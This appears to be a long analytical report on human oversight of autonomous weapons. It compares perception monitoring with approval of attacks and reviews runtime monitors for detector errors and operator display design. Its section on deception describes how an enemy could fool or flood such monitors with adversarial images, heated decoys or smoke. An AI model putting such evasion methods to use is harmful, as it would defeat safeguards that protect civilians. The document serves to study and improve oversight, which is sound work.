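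Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, takes three requirements from research on human–robot teams: operators must be able to observe a weapon's status, predict its behaviour and direct it. Good situation awareness helps an operator realise that automation is performing incorrectly or faces a situation it cannot handle. This is close to monitoring the weapon's perception, but Puscas treats control during use as a complement to limits on the weapon and on where it operates, and draws many of the lessons from vehicle automation.

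Lapses of vigilance are as much a problem for a monitor as for someone with a veto. One remedy, which Puscas takes from a British Ministry of Defence think tank, is to have operators search for defined objects and explore anomalies. Perception monitoring suits this approach because operators actively compare the weapon's labels with known buses.

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, reproduce Boutin and Woodcock's list of six features of meaningful human control. These include a person's ability to evaluate and monitor how reliable the system is, understanding how it works, and defining its mission precisely.

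*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from outside the debate on weapons, distinguishes "real-time oversight" from "systemic oversight". In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's report. In systemic oversight, people watch a system's behaviour across many cases for problems such as a gradual loss of accuracy, then retrain or redesign it. Perception monitoring also looks beyond single outputs, but a weapon's supervisor has minutes where a hospital may have weeks, and an enemy may be trying to fool the software.

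Rules for changing the level of human control mid-mission also have precedents. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the setting and the way the weapon performs its tasks determine how much human control the law should require. Adding "if the weapon flags six vehicles in 50, then a person must approve each attack" would extend these rules only slightly. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) cites a Pentagon directive under which a weapon that can't complete an engagement in the intended time must end it or ask for more human input. A counting rule would also require more human input, but the trigger would be the number of flagged vehicles instead of time. Firlej and Taeihagh argue that operators need guidelines on when to override a weapon, and a counting rule would be one.

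### What justifies relying on the weapon

A supervisor who lets the weapon continue relies on identifications she hasn't examined. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) uses the philosophy of knowledge to work out when such reliance is justified. She quotes a 2018 report in which the UN group of experts on these weapons says that an operator must know the weapon's characteristics, be assured that they suit the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions and comply with the law. Devitt shortens this to knowing that the system is reliable and appropriate to the context.

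On a traditional account, knowledge is a true belief that the believer has good reason to hold, so a person can be right without knowing. Devitt imagines a soldier who sees Médecins Sans Frontières helping someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. The soldier is right, but only by luck, since the organisation also helps fighters.

Even a good reason may not be enough. In another of her examples, a normally reliable data feed shows a soldier in a tank that people are walking past the target. An enemy has faked the feed to stop the attack, but civilians happen to be in the street. The soldier's belief is true and well founded, yet the soldier would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases.

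One solution Devitt discusses comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the facts, meaning that the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. The drones' label for a military truck can be correct and still fail this test, because they might well have given a refrigerated lorry the same label. The supervisor can't discover this by studying that one truck, however carefully. She has to see what the software does with vehicles that are not military trucks, which is part of a monitor's job.

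Devitt also draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can explain how. She finds this useful for weapons because people could then test and trust software whose inner workings are obscure. Reliabilism also supports monitoring, because if the supervisor's trust rests on the reliability of the process, somebody has to keep checking that the process is still reliable. Certification, which Cummings recommends in Technology and Society, provides evidence of reliability under test conditions, which may differ from the conditions where the weapon is used.

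Reliabilism faces the generality problem, the difficulty of saying which process has to be reliable, and here the problem is practical. In familiar conditions the example weapon classifies about 98% of all vehicles correctly, but only 49% of its flags are right, and it may nearly always be wrong about refrigerated lorries after sunset. A supervisor who knows only the first figure is justified in believing that the weapon classifies most vehicles correctly, but she needs to know how often it is right when it flags this kind of vehicle in these conditions.

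Devitt holds that the standard of evidence a machine must meet depends on what it is about to do. She imagines a drone that can navigate and classify images on the basis of probable belief, but must meet a much stricter standard, with appropriate human input, before a lethal attack. She also expects people to demand far more competence from a weapon than from a soldier, because one error could recur in hundreds or thousands of copies. This suggests that doubt about the drone's perception is enough reason for a human monitor to suspend attacks but not to recall the drone, since the monitor needs to see how it labels vehicles in flight to judge its perception.

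Devitt's chapter is about designing and reviewing weapons, so applying it to a supervisor during a mission goes slightly beyond its scope. She asks how competent a weapon must be before an authority releases it into combat, but she doesn't give a numerical threshold.

### Monitoring compared with approval

CNA (2018) argues that international talks should focus less on the process of human control and more on how far states reduce mistaken attacks. The example of the invented road allows the monitor and the approver to be compared by that outcome. In the table, the monitor stops the weapon 50 vehicles after conditions change, and the approver again rejects 80% of wrong nominations and 5% of right ones.

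| Supervision of 1,000 vehicles | Familiar conditions: wrongful attacks | Familiar conditions: lawful attacks | Changed conditions: wrongful attacks | Changed conditions: lawful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 20 | 19 | 98 | 19 |
| Approver | about 4 | 18 | about 20 | 18 |
| Monitor | about 20 | 19 | about 5 | about 1 |
| Approver and monitor | about 4 | 18 | about 1 | about 1 |

The approver does better than the monitor when errors are scattered, but worse when they share a cause. Choosing one design solely to minimize wrongful attacks would favor monitoring only if conditions changed on more than about 52% of missions, which would mean the war was very unstable or the weapon very badly tested.

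The monitor's result in familiar conditions assumes that she does nothing because she sees no pattern. But if she checked what the weapon had hit, she would find that half of its attacks were wrong. That record is so appalling that she should have the weapon taken off this road whether or not anything has changed, yet a monitor who watches only for change would leave it in use.

The comparison also overstates the monitor's advantage in changed conditions, but for a different reason. Her advantage comes from stopping the weapon, and by then it has made five wrongful attacks for one lawful one. An approver who also stopped the weapon after 50 vehicles would allow only about one wrongful attack. The two differ in how likely they are to realise that it is time to stop. The approver sees one nomination after another and may treat each bad one as a separate mistake. But in this example the approver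 rejects about 43% of nominations in familiar conditions and 68% in changed ones, so a colleague who counted her refusals would get a warning without any extra sensor.

#### If detection is slow

The number of wrongful attacks before the stop depends on traffic as well as on the supervisor:

*wrongful attacks before the stop = vehicles per minute × minutes until the stop × share of vehicles wrongly flagged*

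With ten vehicles a minute, a five-minute delay and a share of 0.098, that makes 4.9.

| Time until the stop | Wrongful attacks, monitor alone | Wrongful attacks, approver and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 5 | about 1 |
| 10 minutes | about 10 | about 2 |
| 20 minutes | about 20 | about 4 |
| 50 minutes | about 49 | about 10 |
| Never (100 minutes) | 98 | about 20 |

A monitor who takes 20 minutes does no better than an approver working alone, and the approver would also have preserved 18 lawful attacks. If drones with the same software patrol ten such roads, a five-minute delay allows 49 wrongful attacks. But 50 vehicles pass across the ten roads in half a minute, so one person who saw all the results together could find the pattern much sooner than ten people who each watched one road. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, suggests a slower way to combine results,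 a formal database of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation safety.

#### If one person does both jobs

The bottom row of the first comparison is calculated as if monitoring did not make approval less accurate. That may be roughly true when two people divide the work, as long as the same bad video doesn't mislead both of them, but it probably isn't when one person does both jobs. Suppose that watching for patterns distracts her so much that she rejects only 60% of wrong nominations. She allows about 8 wrongful attacks in familiar conditions, twice as many as an undistracted approver, and about 2 in changed conditions if she stops the weapon after 50 vehicles. On those figures, adding monitoring to her job reduces wrongful attacks only if conditions change on more than about 18% of missions.

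### Objections

#### The supervisor may have nothing to compare with

A monitor who sees only the weapon's own picture of its surroundings is little better off than an approver who sees only an icon. Some errors also start in the data a weapon is given, before it perceives anything. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) describes two cases from this year's war with Iran. According to CNN, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error. On the first day of the war, a US strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating thinks outdated data was the likely cause. Neither case involved an autonomous weapon, but as with the embassy in Belgrade, a weapon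 given the same data could have made the same mistake, and a monitor comparing its labels with images might have seen nothing wrong.

Commanders can answer part of this objection by arranging an independent source of information before launch and requiring it for any attack. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally confirms a target through its own classification, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses the other two and has only its own camera, it may have to withdraw. Jensen and Sharp, at the Lieber Institute, similarly note that the Soviet officer who didn't report a false missile alarm relied on information his computer didn't have.

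Extra sources help a supervisor catch a misperception only if they don't share it. In Ramos's case, the radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all agreed on the same mistake. Near friendly troops, a supervisor can often find a separate source. Deep in enemy territory, the weapon's own sensor may be the only one there, in which case she can't usefully monitor what the weapon perceives.

#### A correct picture can still lead to an unlawful attack

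Checking that a weapon perceives its surroundings correctly can't fix a target profile that civilian lorries also match. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, proposes rules on what such profiles may contain. Correctly identifying a military truck also doesn't settle whether attacking it would be proportionate, for example if it is parked beside a clinic.

Planners can base part of the judgement about whether to attack on things a weapon can perceive, for example by forbidding attacks when the software detects anyone on foot within 100 metres. The monitor then has to check whether the software detects people reliably. But the value of destroying a particular truck changes during a battle, and a person has to assess it, either in advance for a whole class of targets or at the time, when deciding whether to approve the attack. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence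 and robotics* holds that the need for direct human control grows with the complexity of the task and the environment. The objection to relying on monitoring alone is therefore right in towns and on busy roads, where a person must also approve attacks, but it matters much less on the open sea with no civilian ships nearby.

#### Nobody decides on the particular death

Under perception monitoring, a person allows the weapon to continue without anyone deciding that a particular driver should die. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Sharkey wants a commander or operator to have full awareness of the target area when starting each specific attack, and someone looking for patterns among hundreds of vehicles lacks that awareness.

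Deveraux, who writes for the US Army War College, thinks this kind of objection overlooks the human decisions made before activation. He argues that a human is "always in the loop" because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. He wants policy to define good human judgement throughout the process rather than focus narrowly on what an operator can do after activation. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes McFarland's view that no rules of humanitarian law seem to rule out "a degree of reliance on machines". Castellanos-Jankiewicz instead sees a gap in the law, because he thinks laws that govern human decisions don't cover these weapons.

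Deveraux's reply answers the charge that nobody is responsible, since a commander can answer for sending this weapon to this road. But it does not justify leaving out supervision after launch. The people who launched the drones in the afternoon did not decide to attack refrigerated lorries, because no one knew that the software would misclassify the lorries as military trucks.

The reply also doesn't satisfy someone who believes that every killing needs its own human decision. The dispute is about whether machine killing is wrong because machines make mistakes or because no person made the choice. Monitoring addresses the first concern to the extent that it prevents mistakes, but better perception does nothing about the second. Of the two designs, only approval could address that, provided that the approver really deliberates. The objection is strongest for weapons aimed at people and very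 weak for those aimed at incoming missiles.

#### Some people die before anyone notices

If the monitor learns only from attacks, her evidence comes from the deaths of people in the first few lorries. But she can learn in other ways. *Firearm Detection and Segmentation Using an Ensemble of Semantic Neural Networks*, a 2020 engineering paper, suggests that a person check a network's decisions during training to reveal its common mistakes. The paper condemns the use of its system in autonomous weapons, but the precaution makes sense for any classifier.

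Commanders could take a similar precaution in the field by having the drones label the first 50 vehicles without permission to attack. If the lorries were already on the road, this would prevent all five wrongful attacks, but also about one lawful one. If the trial ended before sunset, it would prevent none of the wrongful attacks. The drones should therefore lose permission to attack whenever the light, weather, height or area changes, until the supervisor has repeated the trial.

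Some changes will still surprise everyone. In that case, approval from the start would reduce the five wrongful attacks to about one. An alarm that led her to stop the weapon after ten vehicles would do about as well, even without an approver.

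## Software that detects perception errors

A runtime monitor is software that runs beside the perception system and signals when that system's output may be unreliable. It is designed to give a supervisor earlier warning of faults like the one with the refrigerated lorries. It can check every image without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, but in recent tests most monitors either missed many errors or raised many false alarms.

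### From image to alarm

A monitor may receive the raw sensor data, facts about the mission such as height and time of day, the numbers inside the detector's neural network, and the detector's final labels, confidence scores and tracks. It uses some or all of these to compute a score that should be higher when an error is more likely. If the score reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The weapon's designers decide what the alarm does, such as suspending attacks, switching to another sensor or requiring a person's approval.

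*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. Some check whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, others whether an image resembles the training images, and others whether the network's response to the image shows signs of an error. The results can differ, because a network sometimes reads an unfamiliar image correctly and sometimes misreads a familiar one. For the lorries, a crude check of operating conditions would have been enough, such as a rule that suspends attacks at sunset, which doesn't require analysing an image.

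*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for object detectors in self-driving cars that use lidar, a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser pulses. The monitor signals that the detector has missed something on the road ahead, but not what or where it is. A weapon's supervisor who got such an alarm would know to hold fire, but would have to search the whole picture to find what the detector had missed.

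### How to score a monitor

Suppose a detector misreads 100 of 1,000 images. A monitor flags 80 of those 100 images and 180 of the 900 that the detector read correctly. The monitor's detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. Only 80 of its 260 alarms, or 31%, are correct, because correctly read images greatly outnumber misread ones, just as civilian vehicles outnumber lawful targets on the road.

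Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first against the second at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1. Researchers can use AUROC to compare monitors without choosing a threshold, but a monitor on a weapon has to operate at a specific one.

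On a running system, delay matters too. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot safety, defines the alarm time as the first moment at which the score reaches the threshold. The delay to detection follows from it:

*delay = alarm time − time at which the errors began*

In the lorry example, each minute of delay costs about one wrongful attack.

### What monitors measure

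#### Confidence and entropy

The cheapest monitors use the detector's own confidence. Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its confidence over the possible categories:

*entropy = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that the classifier assigns to category *i*. If it gives a vehicle 40% for "military truck", 35% for "civilian lorry" and 25% for "bus", the entropy is about 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three categories. If it gives 90%, 7% and 3%, the entropy is about 0.56 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, only the first identification triggers an alarm. If the software labels a refrigerated lorry "military truck" with 90% confidence, there is no alarm, because the entropy is below the threshold even though the label is wrong.

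Confidence is an even worse guide to missed objects, which have no score. Yatbaz and colleagues used the highest confidence score in each lidar scan to predict whether the detector had missed an object. The AUROC was 0.436, worse than guessing. They think this is because scans with missed objects tend to contain more objects, so at least one is more likely to get a high score.

#### Disagreement among models

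Designers can also train several networks separately, run them all on the same image and have the software raise an alarm when their answers differ. A version that needs less computation runs one network several times, switching off random parts each time. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) point out in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* that neither method has a guarantee and that both become less reliable under distribution shift.

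Disagreement between the networks reveals an error only if at least one of them doesn't make it. If they were all trained on the same photographs, they will probably all mislabel the refrigerated lorries.

#### Distance from the training data

Another approach describes each image by a list of numbers, either simple ones such as brightness or the values inside the network, and measures how far that list is from those of the training images. A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the few most similar training images. The Mahalanobis distance uses the distance from the average, adjusted for how much each number normally varies. If the numbers vary independently, it is

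*distance = √ Σ ((value − training average) ÷ training spread)²*

Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 120 with a spread of 10, and an average contrast of 50 with a spread of 5. An image taken at dusk has a brightness of 90 and a contrast of 46. It is 3 spreads from the average in brightness and 0.8 in contrast, so its combined distance from the average is √(9 + 0.64), or about 3.1. If the alarm threshold were 3, this image would trigger an alarm.

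A detector doesn't necessarily misread an unusual image. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested three monitors of this general type on 2,693 ordinary photographs to see whether they could detect when a detector had missed a person. Their AUROCs were 0.525 to 0.543, barely better than guessing. On single images in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches and cartoons, their AUROCs averaged 0.524 to 0.689.

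These scores may also fail when the camera moves to a new place. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) used recorded surveillance video to test whether nearest-neighbour scores could pick out unusual events, such as a bicycle on a footpath. The average AUROC was 0.704 when the normal footage and the test footage came from the same dataset, and 0.499 when they came from different ones. The Mahalanobis distance did no better. The network that performed best on familiar scenes had the largest drop in performance on new ones. Rashidi tested for unusual events, not a detector's mistakes, but a weapon's monitor that relied on such scores might also become useless when the drones moved to another road.

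#### Agreement between sensors

A colour camera and a thermal camera fail in different conditions, so comparing their images can expose errors that neither reveals alone. For example, in *When One Modality Is Not Enough*, Markoff, Praschl and colleagues (2026) used drones with both cameras to find red deer in Austrian forests and tell adult males from the rest. From above, the main clue is the antlers.

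On a June flight, the two cameras gave conflicting results for one male. Software first matched the colour and thermal tracks to the same animal because they stayed close together over many images. A classifier for each camera then labelled the animal's sex in every clear image, with each label counting as a vote. The result was "female" for the colour camera and "male" for the thermal one. A monitor that compared the votes would have raised an alarm, but couldn't have shown which camera was right. To judge that, the operator would need to know that antlers are warm in early summer, while they are growing, and cold by September. The thermal camera was therefore the better guide on this flight, but in September it would hardly have shown the antlers.

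On the same flight, the colour and thermal classifiers both labelled another male "female" in most images, so comparing their results would not have revealed the error. The colour classifier labelled him "male" in only 17 of 157 clear images and the thermal classifier in 59. The images did contain evidence of his sex, however, because a classifier trained on colour and thermal images together labelled him "male" in 145 of the 157.

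Both cameras' classifiers mistook four of the eight males for females, and they disagreed about the other four. A system that relied on either camera and used the other as a check would have misidentified six males, raised an alarm for only two of them, and raised two needless alarms. Eight animals are too few for a reliable error rate, but the likely cause, a shortage of training images for one class, is common. Only 556 of the 3,908 training images showed males, and Markoff and colleagues think this made the single-camera classifiers prone to miss them.

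Requiring the two cameras to agree worked much better for rejecting false detections. The cameras produced 94 tracks, of which 60 formed 30 matched pairs, all of them real deer. Of the 34 unmatched tracks, only one was a real deer, a male that the thermal camera never picked up. This suggests that a weapon should attack an object only if both cameras detect it, but hold fire if either one detects a person, because a matching rule would discard a person whom only one camera detected, as it did the male deer.

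A monitor can also assess a sensor as a whole. *TriNetra* (2026) describes a surveillance system that scores how reliable its thermal image looks and gives that image less weight when the score drops. When the thermal image was deliberately corrupted, the system's mean average precision was 43.6%, compared with 38.4% with fixed weights. On clean images there was almost no difference. But the score didn't change when the thermal camera was out of alignment with the system's other camera, a fault that could match the heat of a truck with the picture of the bus beside it.

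#### Consistency over time and with physical limits

Some errors produce results that can't be true. A simple check is to divide the distance an object appears to have moved by the time between images, and raise an alarm if the speed is impossible. If the track of a bus jumps 60 metres in one second, the bus would have to be travelling at 216 kilometres an hour, so the software has probably attached the track to another vehicle. Dario and colleagues list similar checks for boxes of an implausible size or shape, labels that flip and objects that suddenly appear. They note that such rules need an expert in the application.

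Learning from sequences of scans helps only slightly. Yatbaz and colleagues trained a monitor on the detector's internal values, and using four consecutive scans instead of one raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. They measured this gain on recorded drives, in which the monitor could not affect the car. Consistency checks also can't reveal an error that stays the same, such as software labelling a lorry "military truck" in every image.

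#### Models trained to predict failure

Engineers can run the detector on images where they know the right answer, record where it fails, and train a second network to predict those failures. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for missed people by comparing the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network. On ordinary photographs, their method distinguished images with missed people from those without, with an AUROC of 0.929. They then set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. In the unflagged images, the detector found 84.5% of the people, compared with 64.3% in all the images.

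Much of that gain disappeared in bad weather, where the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. The AUROC averaged 0.803 across bad weather and five kinds of artwork. These results are good compared with the alternatives, but the monitor had an advantage because, unlike the distance scores, it was trained on examples of failure. It also requires running a second large network, which may be too much for a small drone.

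### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any classifier:

1. Set aside labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on, say 99 of them.
2. Give each example a score for how badly the classifier did, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the correct label.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate *α*, say 10%, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
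4. Take as the threshold the score at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of examples. Here that is 100 × 0.9, the 90th score.
5. For each new object, keep every label whose score would not exceed the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.75, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 25%. If a vehicle's probabilities are 55% for "military truck", 35% for "civilian lorry" and 10% for "bus", the set contains only the first two labels. A weapon could hold fire whenever the set includes a civilian label.

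The set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − *α*, however bad the classifier is. This guarantee requires the new object and the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of the data. In practice, they have to come from the same conditions. The new object's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

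Chenni and colleagues show what happens when this assumption fails. Their software estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a photograph. The only labelled images engineers have are computer-generated, so the team calibrated the software on those and tested it on real photographs. In up to 43.5% of the photographs, its set of possible answers looked valid but excluded the true one. Altering the calibration images to resemble the real ones cut these failures to at most 3.3%. This required unlabelled photographs from the new conditions, which an army might not have before its first mission in a new place.

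The mix of objects also has to stay the same, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) emphasises. Suppose engineers calibrate a weapon where half the vehicles are military, and its sets include the right label for 99% of military vehicles and 91% of civilian ones. The average is 95%. On a road where only 2% of vehicles are military, the average falls to about 91%, although the rate for each type of vehicle has not changed. The 95% average always overstated the protection for civilians. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026), which studies software that finds moments in videos from descriptions, reports that one model's sets were right 88% of the time overall but only 75% in the "long" category.

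Even a valid guarantee may not be very useful. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026), Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues produced sets of labels for road users in driving images. The sets contained the right label 99.85% of the time but averaged 1.77 labels each, so a weapon that held fire whenever a set had more than one label would often hold fire. Allowing errors in 10% of cases would make the sets smaller, but it would also permit about 100 sets without the right label for every 1,000 vehicles on the road, five times the number of lawful targets. An object that the detector never found has no set at all. *SCORE* (2026), on drones flying through cluttered spaces, states that conformal prediction cannot certify obstacles that the sensors didn't perceive, and that a second sensor is needed to detect what a blinded one misses.

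### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold catches more errors but stops the weapon more often. The table shows this trade-off for the best monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested. Their tests used 6,019 scans from 50 minutes of recorded driving. The detector had missed at least one object in 918 of those scans. The counts are calculated from their published rates.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Scans with a miss that raise no alarm | Needless alarms | Alarms that are right |
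|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 459 | about 1,220 | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | about 184 | about 2,560 | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | about 92 | about 3,270 | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | about 46 | about 3,870 | 18% |

When the monitor built by Yatbaz and colleagues is set to catch half of the errors, it raises fewer than three false alarms for each error caught. Increasing the share caught from 90% to 95% adds about 13 false alarms for each additional error caught. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the monitor should support other evidence and not serve as the only alarm.

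Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. The usual rule is to raise an alarm if

*chance of an error > cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + cost of a missed error)*

If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless stop, the weapon should stop whenever the chance of an error exceeds one in eleven, or 9%. In the driving data, the detector missed something in 15% of the scans. A weapon that fails that often should stop by default and attack only when the monitor gives good evidence that the weapon's perception is correct.

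Dario and colleagues combined three monitors on a system that finds the runway during landing. The monitors checked the aircraft's position and angle, the image's general appearance, and the detector's internal values, respectively. The detector was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 single synthetic images. Together, the monitors rejected 48% of the images it got wrong, but also 39% of those it got right. The researchers take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but say the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

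These methods complement each other less than they appear to. On its own, the check of the image's appearance rejected about 20% of the wrong images and 19% of the right ones, and the check of position did only slightly better. Rejecting images at random would have done nearly as well. The monitor that used the detector's internal values rejected about 20% of the wrong images but only 8% of the right ones.

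#### When an alarm changes what happens next

The runway, missed-person and spacecraft tests used single images, and the lidar, surveillance and deer tests used recorded sequences. Tests on running systems are rarer and less encouraging. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors for robots that act on camera images and instructions. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test, the monitors passed 61 of 75 standard checks of detection and timing. But when each alarm triggered an intervention, none of the 15 did better than never intervening, and only 5 did better than alarms raised at random at the same rate.

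That result doesn't transfer directly to weapons, because a drone that holds fire can often look again, while a robot that stops may fail at its task. But it does show that an alarm can score well on detection and still be useless. The same alarm's usefulness changed with the response to it, so designers have to choose the alarm and the response together.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) used nine kinds of disturbance to test monitors on software agents that learn control tasks by trial and error. For eight of the nine, the monitor with the best AUROC also had the fewest false alarms at a 95% detection rate, so AUROC was a good way to choose among monitors. But it did not reliably indicate whether a monitor was good enough. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, had high false-alarm rates overall even though its AUROC was useful for some disturbances.

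*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) used conformal prediction to set limits on the error of a camera that guides an aircraft to a refuelling hose. In a flight with the system in control, the limits held for 716 of 790 measurements (90.6%), against a target of 90%. The calibration data came from similar earlier runs with a different controller, and the paper acknowledges that they were not exchangeable with the new flight. All 790 measurements came from a single flight, and those taken moments apart are much alike, so they provide far less evidence than 790 independent tests would.

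### What gets past a monitor

#### Confident errors

Many monitors depend, directly or indirectly, on the detector being less confident when it is wrong. In Lehmann and colleagues' cloud tests, the satellite-image models mostly were not less confident when they were wrong. Conformal prediction can have the same weakness. The spacecraft software gives each predicted point a circle that should contain the true point, and the circle is smaller when the network is more confident, so a network that is confident but wrong produces a small circle in the wrong place.

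#### Shared blind spots

A monitor that uses the detector's own internal values may fail for the same reason as the detector. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the runway images, the detector misread 82% of them. The monitor that used the detector's internal values rejected only about 6% of those errors. The simple check of brightness and similar properties rejected every noisy image, including the 18% that the detector had read correctly.

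A separate check can still perform poorly. In light fog, the same simple check rejected 37% of the images the system got wrong and 41% of those it got right, slightly worse than chance. Monitors that measure different things are useful, but at least one of them has to respond to whatever is causing the errors.

#### Deception

Zimmermann and colleagues tested their monitor only on natural variation, and say that images altered to fool both of its networks could get past it. An enemy who captured a drone could use its software to search for such alterations. Comparing data from different types of sensors makes deception harder, because a decoy has to look right to both a visible-light camera and a heat sensor, but a dummy tank with a heater inside might fool both.

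An enemy can also set off the alarm on purpose, and a few smoke pots could be enough. If every alarm suspends attacks, this would protect any civilians nearby, but it would also tempt commanders to raise the alarm threshold or switch the monitor off.

### Evidence from military systems

Almost all of these results come from civilian systems. No armed force appears to have published detection and false-alarm rates for a runtime monitor on a weapon in service. Military researchers have published tests of detectors, which show that detectors make many errors a monitor would need to catch. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on 3,316 images from military sites in France and Norway, with tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people, some behind trees or in snow.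 The best detector's average precision approached 30%. The test put military and civilian vehicles in one category, so this score doesn't measure whether the detector can tell them apart. Liezenga and colleagues, who work for European defence companies and research institutes including Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and TNO, conclude that detectors still need training on military images. Armed forces presumably train their own detectors on such images.

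Public research on unfamiliar inputs in military imagery relies mainly on a few sets of radar images. In the standard test, engineers train on images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees, a much smaller change than those that made the networks fail in Shaya's experiments. A companion set pairs these images with simulated ones. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) warns that the companion set's makers used detailed knowledge of the actual vehicles to match the two, which is unlikely to be possible in operations. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the paired images to study outliers, but its test material includes 7,200 images of random noise, which are far easier to reject than images of an unfamiliar lorry.

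Some conclusions from civilian research still apply to military systems. The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability in any setting, and any system will produce many needless alarms when errors are rare. Confident errors also occur in military software, as the US Air Force found with its experimental target-recognition program. The actual rates can't carry over, because armed forces may have better sensors and large classified collections of images, but they also face ruins, camouflage and opponents who are trying to fool them, and outsiders can't tell which of these matters more.

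## What the operator's display and controls must provide

The operator's chance of catching an error depends largely on what the screen shows besides an alarm or a target label, and on what she can make the weapon do. An alarm that reads "perception unreliable" leaves her to find out what went wrong, and a target nomination that reads "military truck" gives her nothing to check.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that names four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must know enough to recognise a problem, have the means to intervene, be in control of her own actions (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and be motivated to do the job well. The display provides the knowledge, and the controls provide the means to intervene. A bad display can also undermine the third condition by exhausting her.

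### What each task requires

| Role | Information | Time | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | The image behind the label, the next most likely label, live video of the target and its surroundings, the target's recent movements, and a source the software didn't use | Enough for a real check, because the weapon waits | Approve with conditions, refuse, ask for another look |
| Person with a veto | The same, plus a countdown to the last moment at which she can stop the attack | What is left of the flight, less all the delays | Break off one attack, pause every weapon at once |
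| Perception monitor | Everything the software has detected, including what it ignored; the health of each sensor and the age of its data; independent imagery; counts of flags and labels over time | Minutes, but attacks continue until she acts | Pause, exclude an area or target class, demand approval, recall, stop; move a camera or try the software on known objects |

The system ignores objects it labels harmless, but it also discards every detection below its confidence threshold, and a missed pedestrian may be among them. The operator's display could draw these discarded detections as faint outlines that she can switch on and off. It shouldn't show them all the time, because rocks and shadows would fill the screen. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) lists both information overload and missing information among the obstacles to understanding a battlefield,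 and a designer who fixes one can easily cause the other.

The monitor also needs help seeing patterns. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had given to 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every answer in turn, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. An approver may get close to 15 seconds for each nomination, although marking tests is very different from war.

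### A bus marked as a military truck

Suppose a drone's software mislabels a bus as a military truck. A poor display shows the operator a red box on a map with the words "military truck, 91%", which gives her no particular reason to doubt the label.

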